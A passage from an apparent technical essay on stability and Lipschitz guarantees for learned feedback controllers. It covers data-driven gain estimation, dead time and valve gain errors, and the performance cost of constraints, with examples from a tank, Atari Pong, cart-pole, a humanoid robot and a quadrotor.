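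These bounds limit average differences over a run, so a brief large difference could still occur. A limit on the peak difference is often more useful for step tests. Verhoek and colleagues extend their incremental analysis to the L∞-gain, which measures signals by their peak.

### Measuring how far a system is from linear

Process-control researchers, including Allgöwer, Helbig and Marquardt, developed nonlinearity measures to quantify how well a linear model can describe a nonlinear system. Martin and Allgöwer (2020), in *Iterative data-driven inference of nonlinearity measures via successive graph approximation*, use this definition for a system N:

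Φ = the smallest value, over all linear models G in a chosen set, of the largest ‖N(u) − G(u)‖/‖u‖

Here ‖u‖ is the overall size of the input signal. Φ is the gain of the error that remains after the best linear approximation. A linear system in the chosen set has Φ = 0. For the tank with a core of 0.5 and a φ with Lipschitz constant 0.1, Φ is at most 0.5, while the linear core has a gain of 2.

The measure fits existing engineering practice, because engineers can design for the linear model and treat the remainder as an uncertainty of known size. However, Φ is a finite gain for the error, not an incremental gain. The tank that alternates between 3.68 and 4.21 also has a Φ of at most 0.5. A small Φ therefore supports rough predictions of size, but the engineer still needs an incremental property to conclude that the loop settles.

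Martin and Allgöwer estimate Φ from experiments on an unknown system, assuming a known Lipschitz constant L for the map from input signals to output signals. If input u₁ produced output y₁, the output for any other input u must lie within L·‖u − u₁‖ of y₁. Their algorithm divides the possible inputs into boxes, finds the box where the deviation from the linear model could be largest and runs the next experiment there, much as in the 13-test example. Without measurement noise, the estimate converges to the true value.

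They also have to exclude very small inputs. Near zero, the only relevant fact is that zero input gives zero output, so the relative error could be as large as L regardless of the other test results.

For systems whose equations are polynomials, Martin and Allgöwer (2021) obtain guaranteed upper bounds on input-output properties from a finite number of noisy measurements in *Data-driven inference on optimal input-output properties of polynomial systems*. A loop with a neural policy usually falls outside this class because rectified linear units and tanh are not polynomials. An engineer could still apply the method to the plant alone if its equations are polynomial.

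### Gain errors and dead time

All these counts assume that the guarantee holds on the real plant. The real valve multiplies the policy's slope by its own gain, and the table shows what remains of the guarantee for slopes between −1.8 and −0.2:

| Valve gain, relative to the model | Steepest effective slope | Guaranteed rate | Limit on the effect of an inflow difference D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1.62 | 0.82 | 5.6·D |
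| 1.00 | −1.80 | 0.80 | 5·D |
| 1.05 | −1.89 | 0.89 | 9.1·D |
| 1.10 | −1.98 | 0.98 | 50·D |
| 1.11 | −2.00 | none | none |

The guarantee loses most of its value for extrapolation before the extra gain reaches the limit of 11 per cent. With 10 per cent more gain, the loop still contracts, but an inflow difference that changes sign at every step can produce an effect 50 times its size. An engineer who knew only the new rate would need 1,000 tests where 100 had been enough.

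To keep the rate of 0.8 when the valve gain may be wrong by 20 per cent in either direction, a designer has to restrict the policy's slopes to between −1.5 and −0.25.

Dead time, the delay before an action affects the measurement, is harder on the certificate. With one sample of dead time, the tank follows

e(t+1) = e(t) + π(e(t−1)) + d(t)

A linear policy −k·e now stabilises the tank only if k is between 0 and 1, half the previous range. At k = 1, the error oscillates for ever.

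A nonlinear policy can hide the problem from small tests. Suppose the slope is −0.5 for errors up to 1 in either direction and −1.5 beyond. Without dead time, the loop contracts at a rate of 0.5, comfortably better than required. With one sample of dead time and no inflow, it does this:

| Step size | Error at successive time steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 | settles |
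| 2 | 2, 2, 0, −2, −2, 0, 2 | cycles for ever |
| 3 | 3, 3, −0.5, −4, −3.75, 1.25, 5.875 | diverges |

The successful test at size 1 reveals the dead time, because the error does not change during the first step. An engineer who compares the recording with the model's prediction would see that the proof is valid only for the wrong model and doesn't apply here. An engineer who has the same proof but only checks that the loop settled would expect all three steps to settle.

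The incremental small-gain condition can provide a new proof. With one sample of dead time and the linear policy −0.4·e, the loop's gain from an extra action to the delayed error is 2.72. The learned part may have any Lipschitz bound below 1/2.72, or about 0.37, so the whole policy can have slopes from about −0.77 to −0.03, compared with −2 to 0 without dead time. Some steeper policies may also work, since the condition is only sufficient.

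Wang and colleagues list time delays among the uncertainties their method can represent, but none of their examples includes one. An example with a delay would be a more informative test than the thruster error for chemical plants, where transport through pipes often causes dead time.

### Why data can refute a gain but not prove it

An engineer can disprove a claimed contraction rate by comparing two runs. The two-slope tank policy introduced at the beginning settles after steps of 3 and 2.9, so either test alone would pass. But one time step after the change, the errors are −2.5 and −2.35, so the gap between the runs has grown from 0.1 to 0.15. This growth reveals the steep slope and rules out any rate below 1 with K = 1.

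On a real plant, the engineer must allow for noise and unknown disturbances. If each reading may be wrong by 0.05, the measured gap may be wrong by 0.1, and this pair of tests would be inconclusive. The inputs must differ enough for the effect to exceed the noise.

No finite number of tests can prove an upper limit on the gain without some prior assumption. *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the L2-gain* (Sharf, 2020) gives a simple argument for this. Suppose every tested input produces an output of zero. The system might always produce zero, or it might produce an output whose size is L times the distance from the input to the nearest tested one. Both would give identical test results, but the second has a large gain between the tested inputs if L is large. More tests shrink the gaps, but the gain can still be arbitrarily large if L can.

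Researchers therefore assume a value for L. Sharf uses a bound from earlier work by Montenbruck and Allgöwer, which shows how much one test then establishes about its neighbours. If a test input u produces an output H(u), any input u′ within δ of u satisfies

‖H(u′)‖/‖u′‖ ≤ (‖H(u)‖ + L·‖u − u′‖)/(‖u‖ − δ)

For example, suppose L is 5 and a test input of size 1 produces an output of size 2. For inputs within 0.1 of the tested one, the ratio of output to input is at most 2.5/0.9, or about 2.8.

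To bound the gain over all inputs, the engineer must cover the whole set of possible inputs with such neighbourhoods. Sharf proves that an estimate within ε of the true gain requires a number of tests proportional to

(L/ε)^n

where n is the number of values that can vary independently in the input signal. The constant of proportionality depends on the set of inputs. If L/ε is 10, each additional independent value multiplies the number of tests by ten, and halving ε with n = 10 multiplies it by 1,024. This is the same exponential growth as in the grid of 100^m runs.

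A very rough estimate takes far fewer tests. If the set of inputs is symmetric, two tests with opposite inputs are enough to give an upper limit that exceeds the true gain by at most 1.41·L. But this limit is at least 1.41 times the value the engineer had already assumed for L, so it has little practical use.

Sharf's main result is that estimating a system's gain takes roughly as many tests as approximating the whole system, so an engineer who needs only the gain for a small-gain condition saves almost no tests. For linear time-invariant systems, by contrast, the University of Stuttgart's *Data-Driven System Analysis and Control* mentions a necessary and sufficient condition that uses only one recorded input-output sample.

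These methods bound the ordinary gain, but the L they assume is already an incremental gain, so they cannot prove an incremental gain without assuming one first. For that, the engineer needs an assumption about how quickly the slope can change. Suppose the slope of e + π(e) in the tank changes by at most 0.1 per unit of error. Measuring the function every 0.5 units from −5 to 5 takes 21 values and determines the slope everywhere in that range to within 0.05. If all the measured slopes are between −0.75 and 0.75, the loop contracts at a rate of 0.8 or better as long as the error stays in that range.

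*Data-driven system analysis of nonlinear systems using polynomial approximation* (2021) gives a two-state example whose incremental gain, calculated from the known equations, was 1.93. The researchers then inferred a gain from 500 noisy samples, with both states between −0.7 and 0.7. The inferred gain depended on bounds assumed in advance, and it applies only within that range of states.

The learned policy is the easiest part to check because the engineer has the network's weights and can use them to calculate a Lipschitz bound or check the slope in each linear region. The engineer can't assume that the slope changes slowly if the network uses rectified linear units, because it then changes abruptly between regions. Only the plant requires test data, and physical knowledge can often supply the assumption needed to extrapolate from them. For example, one step test is enough to measure a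 valve's gain if the gain is the same at every opening, but a gain that varies with the opening requires steps across the valve's whole range.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Small paired tests would give the most direct evidence about whether a real loop contracts. The engineer repeats a large step with a slightly different inflow or starting level and records whether the gap between the two runs shrinks. Fromion and Scorletti give the theory behind these tests in *Connecting nonlinear incremental Lyapunov stability with the linearizations Lyapunov stability*. On a convex set of starting states, a smooth system is incrementally exponentially stable exactly when small deviations from every trajectory die away exponentially, with the same constants for all trajectories. The tests need to cover large movements as well as operation near steady states, because a loop with several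 state variables can be stable around each steady state and still amplify a deviation on the way between them.

The engineer should also measure the actuator's gain and dead time over its full range and compare them with the range covered by the proof. A certificate for a 5 per cent gain error has little value if the valve's gain varies by 15 per cent. If the plant stays within the certified range over a year of measurements, the proof's dependence on a model becomes a much weaker objection.

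Neither measurement shows how much a guarantee improves predictions in practice. To measure that, researchers would have to train several controllers for the same plant, including an unconstrained network, a Lipschitz-bounded policy, a contracting loop and a PID controller with learned gains. They would record, say, ten step tests for each controller, publish predictions for fifty untested steps and then run those steps. The experiments described so far compare cost, tracking error or stability, and none scores predictions this way.

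If the unconstrained network's responses were as predictable as the contracting loop's, advocates of direct testing would have a strong case for ordinary training. Large errors or unexpected oscillations that appeared only in the unconstrained loop would be evidence for using the constraints. The test steps would have to include sizes and combinations outside the training range, because agreement at familiar setpoints would not show which side is right.

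Researchers could also measure how nonlinear trained policies usually are by calculating each network's range of slopes over its operating range, which needs no plant experiments. If most policies were a linear law plus a part with a small Lipschitz constant, about ten tests might be enough where contraction alone requires a hundred. If their slopes often changed as sharply as the two-slope tank policy's, a few successful step tests would be weak evidence about any larger step.

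## What the constraints cost in control performance

A guarantee can reduce the number of plant tests, but it may also exclude the policy that would have controlled the plant best. A constrained policy can perform worse than an unconstrained one for three reasons:

- The property itself, such as a Lipschitz constant below 2, may exclude the best policy.
- The designer may enforce the property through a loose bound, which also excludes policies that do have the property.
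- Training may fail to find a good policy among those that remain.

Better layers can recover some of the performance lost to a loose bound, and better training can find better policies, but no method can recover the performance lost by requiring the property itself. Most experiments measure only the total drop in performance, not how much comes from each source.

### The least gain an unstable plant needs

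Suppose a plant follows

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

with |a| above 1, so that x grows when there is no control. Let the policy u = π(x) have Lipschitz constant L, and take two states a distance r apart. The plant alone would stretch this distance to |a|·r, and the difference between the two actions can reduce it by at most |b|·L·r. After one step, the distance is therefore at least

(|a| − |b|·L)·r

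If the factor in brackets is above 1, every pair of trajectories separates, whatever the shape of the policy. Preventing this requires

L ≥ (|a| − 1)/|b|

For a = 1.2 and b = 0.1, L must be at least 2. With L = 1.9, the distance grows by at least 1 per cent per step. It could grow by only 35 per cent in a 30-step test, which an operator might overlook, but it would at least double within 70 steps.

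Contraction requires more gain. At a rate of 0.8 with K = 1, the actions at any two states must differ by at least (1.2 − 0.8)/0.1 = 4 times the distance between the states. A measurement error of 0.1 then changes the action by at least 0.4 in any state. Faster contraction on an unstable plant therefore requires a less smooth policy.

An image classifier with a tight Lipschitz bound can be as accurate as an ordinary one, but this is not evidence that a controller with a tight bound will work. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so dividing every score by 100 makes its Lipschitz constant 100 times smaller without changing any of its decisions. But dividing the policy −4·x by 100 gives −0.04·x, and the state of the plant above then grows by nearly 20 per cent per step.

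A designer can supply the missing gain by scaling up the output of a 1-Lipschitz network, as *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) does. The minimum Lipschitz constant L depends on the units of the action. If the units are one-tenth the size, b falls to 0.01 and the minimum L rises from 2 to 20.

### What the property costs in the tank

The tank loop is not unstable without control, so it has no minimum gain of this kind, but a constraint can still raise its running cost. Suppose the designer wants to minimise the sum of e² + ρ·u² over time, where u is the valve action and ρ is the weight on control effort. From a starting error of 1 with no inflow, the policy −k·e costs

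(1 + ρ·k²)/(2·k − k²)

The table gives the lowest cost that each constraint allows:

| ρ | Best policy | No constraint | Lipschitz bound of 0.5 | Lipschitz bound of 0.1 | Contraction at a rate of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.62·e | 1.62 | 1.67 | 5.32 | 1.62 |
| 100 | −0.095·e | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 13.9 |

When control effort is lightly penalised, the best policy reacts strongly, so the contraction constraint does not raise the cost, but a Lipschitz bound of 0.1 more than triples it. When effort is heavily penalised, the best policy reacts weakly. The Lipschitz bounds then do not raise the cost, but contraction at a rate of 0.8 raises it by 32 per cent because it forces the valve to work harder than is worthwhile. A contraction rate of 0.91 would not raise the cost in either case.

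How much a contraction constraint or Lipschitz bound reduces control performance depends on the objective and on how tight the designer makes the constraint.

### Policies that have to jump

Sometimes the best policy is discontinuous, and every finite Lipschitz bound excludes it. Suppose a boat has to pass a post in the middle of a channel. It should steer left if it starts slightly left of centre and right if it starts slightly right. Under a continuous policy, the boat's sideways position when it reaches the post depends continuously on where it starts. Some starting points take it left of the post and others take it right, so at least one in between takes it into the post. A tighter bound widens the range of starting points from which the boat passes too close to the post.

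A limited motor can have the same effect without any obstacle, as in the pendulum swing-up task. If the action ranges from −1 to 1, a policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 can go from one limit to the other only between measurements at least 0.5 apart, and it acts too weakly in between. The pendulum policies with that bound still lost very little reward. The weak action would matter more in a task where the plant spends most of its time near the states where the best action flips.

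### Loose bounds in Atari Pong

The clearest evidence on layer types comes from a video game. In Atari Pong, the policy receives greyscale images and chooses how to move a paddle, and the reward is the difference in score, from −21 to 21. In 2024, Barbara and colleagues trained four networks for each combination of layer and Lipschitz bound. An ordinary convolutional network, the standard type for images, earned an average reward of 20.1. The constrained networks earned:

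| Lipschitz bound | Spectral normalisation | Almost-orthogonal | Cayley | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | −18.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| 10 | −19.4 | −16.9 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| 20 | −18.7 | −9.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 |

At bounds of 20 or less, spectral normalisation and almost-orthogonal layers never produced a winning policy. Sandwich layers with a bound of 10 came within 0.6 points of the ordinary network, and an attacker had to make image changes more than ten times as large to beat them. A Lipschitz constant of 10 therefore reduces performance very little in this game, and the heavy losses with the other two layer types must come from how they enforce the bound or how they train.

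The looseness of the bound explains part of the lost performance. At a bound of 20, the steepest slope the researchers found in the spectrally normalised networks was about 6, compared with 12 for Sandwich layers and 17 for Cayley layers. But at a bound of 60, the spectrally normalised networks reached a slope of about 25, which was steep enough to play well, and still scored only 1.2. Barbara and colleagues suggest that spectrally normalised layers restrict a network to a small set of very smooth functions. They also found that spectrally normalised and almost-orthogonal networks trained extremely slowly, so longer training might close some of the gap.

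Networks with a tighter Lipschitz bound can still perform worse. At a bound of 10, the Cayley networks came closer to the limit than the Sandwich networks, with slopes of 9.0 and 6.9 respectively, but scored lower and were less robust. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent.

These numbers may not apply to a valve, because choosing a paddle movement is closer to classification than to continuous control. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, normally samples moves with probabilities that depend on the network's scores, so a network that can produce only small score differences plays almost at random. This may explain some of the poor results at tight bounds, and it doesn't happen in a policy that outputs a valve position directly. All the networks also used training settings that earlier researchers had chosen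 for the ordinary network.

### How much gain the certificate allows

The Youla-REN experiments give better evidence for feedback control, because the plant was a simulated cart-pole with a continuous action. The learned part had to satisfy a small-gain condition that covered every pole mass. Barbara and colleagues changed one component at a time, keeping a stability guarantee in every version, and each change raised the cost:

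- With a linear learned part, the cost levelled off much higher. The plant was linear for any given mass, but the mass varied, and Barbara and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear policy learned to adapt to it.
- Without the frequency filter, the best cost that training reached was also higher.
- When the learned part received the measurements instead of the prediction errors, performance fell dramatically.

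The published filter and Lipschitz bounds show why the last two changes mattered. With the filter, the learned part could have a gain of up to about 3,400 for the fastest signals but only about 0.04 for the slowest. Without the filter, the limit was 120 at every frequency, because a single limit has to be low enough for the frequency where the loop is most sensitive. When the learned part received the measurements, the same small-gain calculation allowed only 1/227 of the gain at each frequency, because an extra action affects the measurements much more than the prediction errors.

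This loss in performance comes mainly from the conservative certificate, because the small-gain condition also rules out many policies that would keep the cart-pole stable. A designer who gets poor results from a certified controller should therefore check which signals the network receives before giving up the guarantee.

Barbara and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, with and without memory, that had no base controller or constraint, and showed the best results from a range of learning rates. These networks did not reliably find a stabilising policy. Some of those with memory reached about the same cost as the Youla-REN, but only after much more training, and their cost still jumped occasionally as training produced destabilising policies. Even the best of them became unstable in runs longer than the training runs.

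The guarantee did not measurably reduce performance in this task. But the Youla-REN had a plant model and a working base controller, which the ordinary networks lacked. These explain some of its advantage, perhaps most of it.

### When the objective rewards an unstable loop

A lower cost is not always an improvement. In the three-state task where Barbara and colleagues penalised only the control action u, the penalty at each time step was

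|u| + 500·max(|u| − u_max, 0)

where u_max is a soft limit on the action. The plant follows these equations, apart from noise:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₃

ẋ₂ = x₁² − x₂ − 2·x₁·x₃ + x₃

ẋ₃ = −x₂ + u

Unconstrained optimisation favours switching the controller off. This would look harmless in a test with small deviations, which die away without control. But if the uncontrolled plant starts at x₁ = x₃ = 2 and x₂ = 0, x₂ becomes negative. This makes x₃ rise, which pushes x₂ down further, and the state grows without limit.

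The Youla-REN kept the loop stable, with the action mostly inside the soft limit. By the training objective alone, any action scores worse than none, so the stability constraint appears to reduce performance, though an operator would gladly accept that reduction for a stable loop.

Objectives of this kind are common in industry, where companies may want to minimise their use of energy or raw material. The usual alternative to a constraint is to add stability terms to the reward and tune their weights by trial and error. Barbara and colleagues compared their controller only with the base controller, so their results on this task don't show how close it came to the optimal stable policy, or whether a carefully tuned reward would have done as well.

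### Training for smooth actions

Much of the practical interest in Lipschitz constraints comes from the fact that reinforcement learning policies often produce actions that jump even when the state barely changes, which wears out actuators. In *LipsNet*, Song, Duan and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the policy network's high Lipschitz constant. They replace the network with one whose Lipschitz constant adapts, leave the rest of the training method unchanged, and report much smoother actions.

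The successor, *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), treats sensor noise and a steep policy as separate causes of the jumps and uses a different network layer to address each. A Fourier layer splits the observations into frequencies and learns which to suppress as noise. A controller layer then computes the action, and a penalty on its partial derivatives during training keeps its Lipschitz constant low. The paper reports better noise robustness and smoother actions than earlier methods, in simulations and on a small driving robot. Like other gradient penalties, this one provides no proven bound on the Lipschitz constant.

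Dealing with noise separately makes sense because a low Lipschitz constant reduces the response to real deviations as well as to noise. An unstable plant may need the gain that the constraint removes. But filtering also slows the correction of real errors. If the tank policy −0.5·e uses a filtered error, the average of the latest reading and the previous filtered value, the filter cuts independent random noise to about 58 per cent of its size, but the level error decays by a factor of about 0.71 per step instead of 0.5.

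*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* gives figures for both smoothness and effort on a humanoid robot. The policy sets target joint positions 50 times a second, and a fixed proportional-derivative controller in each joint turns them into torques. For one joint with controller stiffness K_p and policy slope J, the effective stiffness is about

K_p·(1 − 0.25·J)

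If K_p is 100, a Lipschitz bound of 2 allows any stiffness from 50 to 150. Tightening the bound towards zero forces the stiffness towards 100, even if the designer wants a softer joint. A stiffness of 40 requires a slope of at least 2.4, which a bound of 2 forbids. The researchers therefore penalised stiffness above a chosen limit instead of the slope itself.

They compared the two penalties with a baseline that had neither. After the same amount of training, all the policies had very similar rewards for following walking commands. The table gives average results from 1,024 simulated robots, where lower is better:

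| Policy | Action jitter (×10⁴) | Joint velocity jitter (×10⁵) | Torque jitter (×10⁵) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.13 | 1.68 | 5.35 | 7.58 |
| Lipschitz penalty, bound of 2 | 3.52 | 1.74 | 4.47 | 5.09 |
| Stiffness penalty, soft setting | 3.19 | 2.03 | 5.04 | 4.99 |

Both penalties smoothed the actions and torques and reduced average energy use by about a third, but the joints moved slightly less smoothly. Energy use varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 5 under each penalty, so the small difference between the two is not meaningful. The gain over the baseline is also less impressive than it looks, because the baseline lacked its usual penalty on action jitter and its other smoothness terms had only a tenth of their usual weight.

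The Lipschitz bound of 2 was close to the lowest that worked, and tighter bounds made the robot unstable. This fits the minimum-gain argument, because the robot falls over without control, but a poorly trained policy could produce the same result.

In a test on the real robot, the researchers dropped a 2.5-kilogram weight tied to its hand by a rope. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the stiffness penalty and 2.4 seconds with the baseline. When the robot stepped on foam pads, the stiffness penalty roughly halved the rotation of its body. The researchers did not report hardware results for the plain Lipschitz penalty.

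### A flight controller that trains more easily

Guarantees can also make training easier. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) adds a REN to a conventional quadrotor controller. The REN receives the prediction errors and the upcoming path, and it adjusts the controller's acceleration command. The REN trained quickly and steadily in simulation. An ordinary network that controlled the quadrotor by itself trained unstably unless the researchers introduced the task in stages, and even then it took longer.

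They compared the result with the conventional controller alone and with nonlinear MPC. The table gives the average position error in metres for three paths that the rotors could follow and three that demanded more thrust than they had:

| Path | Conventional | Nonlinear MPC | With REN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal loop | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Vertical loop | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Figure of eight | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
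| Horizontal loop, too fast | 2.39 | 1.77 | 1.42 |
| Vertical loop, too fast | 5.47 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Figure of eight, too fast | 2.04 | 0.84 | 1.13 |

On the feasible paths, the three controllers performed about equally well. On the three infeasible paths, the REN improved the conventional controller by at least 40 per cent, but MPC was better still on two of them. The REN controller took about 0.6 milliseconds for each calculation, and MPC took about 3 milliseconds.

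The REN controller's main advantage was robustness. Pries and Ryll flew 30 simulated paths with an unexpected sideways force of 15 newtons, about twice the quadrotor's weight. MPC crashed on 27 per cent of them, the conventional controller on 7 per cent and the REN controller on 3 per cent. But the REN had trained with random forces of up to 20 newtons, which must have helped. It also followed the path more closely than the other two in a real flight along a racing course in strong wind.

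The remaining crash may reflect a limit of the guarantee. Pries and Ryll prove contraction assuming that the conventional controller already makes the loop contracting, but rotors with limited thrust cannot do that for arbitrarily large errors. The tracking comparison also did not include an unconstrained network, so the results show that a guaranteed controller can fly very well, but not whether it would fly better without the guarantee.

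### How little comes from real plants

Almost all of these measurements come from simulations, and the rest come from robots and small laboratory machines. The process-control experiments by Bloor's team, Braniff and Tian, and Gokhale's team used simulated reactors, tanks and columns. The measurements provide very little evidence of how much an incremental guarantee would reduce control performance in a working chemical plant, where dead time, fouling and worn valves may matter more than the choice of layer.

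Measuring a small difference in performance on a real plant would take a long time. Suppose the average cost per run differs by 3 per cent between two controllers, and the standard deviation between runs is 10 per cent. An engineer would need about 175 runs with each controller to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. At two hours per run, that is 29 days of continuous testing. Pairing runs under similar conditions would reduce the number needed, but a plant manager may still prefer to use the time for production.

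### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The experiments above changed several things at once. The Youla-REN had a model that the ordinary networks lacked, the humanoid baseline lacked most of its smoothness terms, and the Pong networks all used settings meant for one of them. Any of these could easily outweigh the effect of the constraint.

A fair comparison would give every policy the same plant model, base controller, measurements, measurement scaling and number of trainable parameters, and would tune each with equal effort. The tests would run much longer than the training runs and include disturbances and valve errors that were absent from training. The comparison should also include a well-tuned PID controller with a filter and an unconstrained network trained on noisy and delayed measurements, which is what most engineers would use instead.

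Researchers could then separate the three sources of loss on a plant small enough to solve exactly. In the tank with ρ = 1, the lowest possible cost is 1.62, and the lowest under a Lipschitz bound of 0.5 is 1.67. They would train one constrained network to copy the best policy under that bound, and another from scratch by reinforcement learning. Suppose the copy had a cost of 1.75 and the second network a cost of 2.00. The bound would account for 0.05 of the loss, the network's layers for about 0.08, and reinforcement learning for 0.25. Improving the training would then lower the cost much more than loosening the bound.
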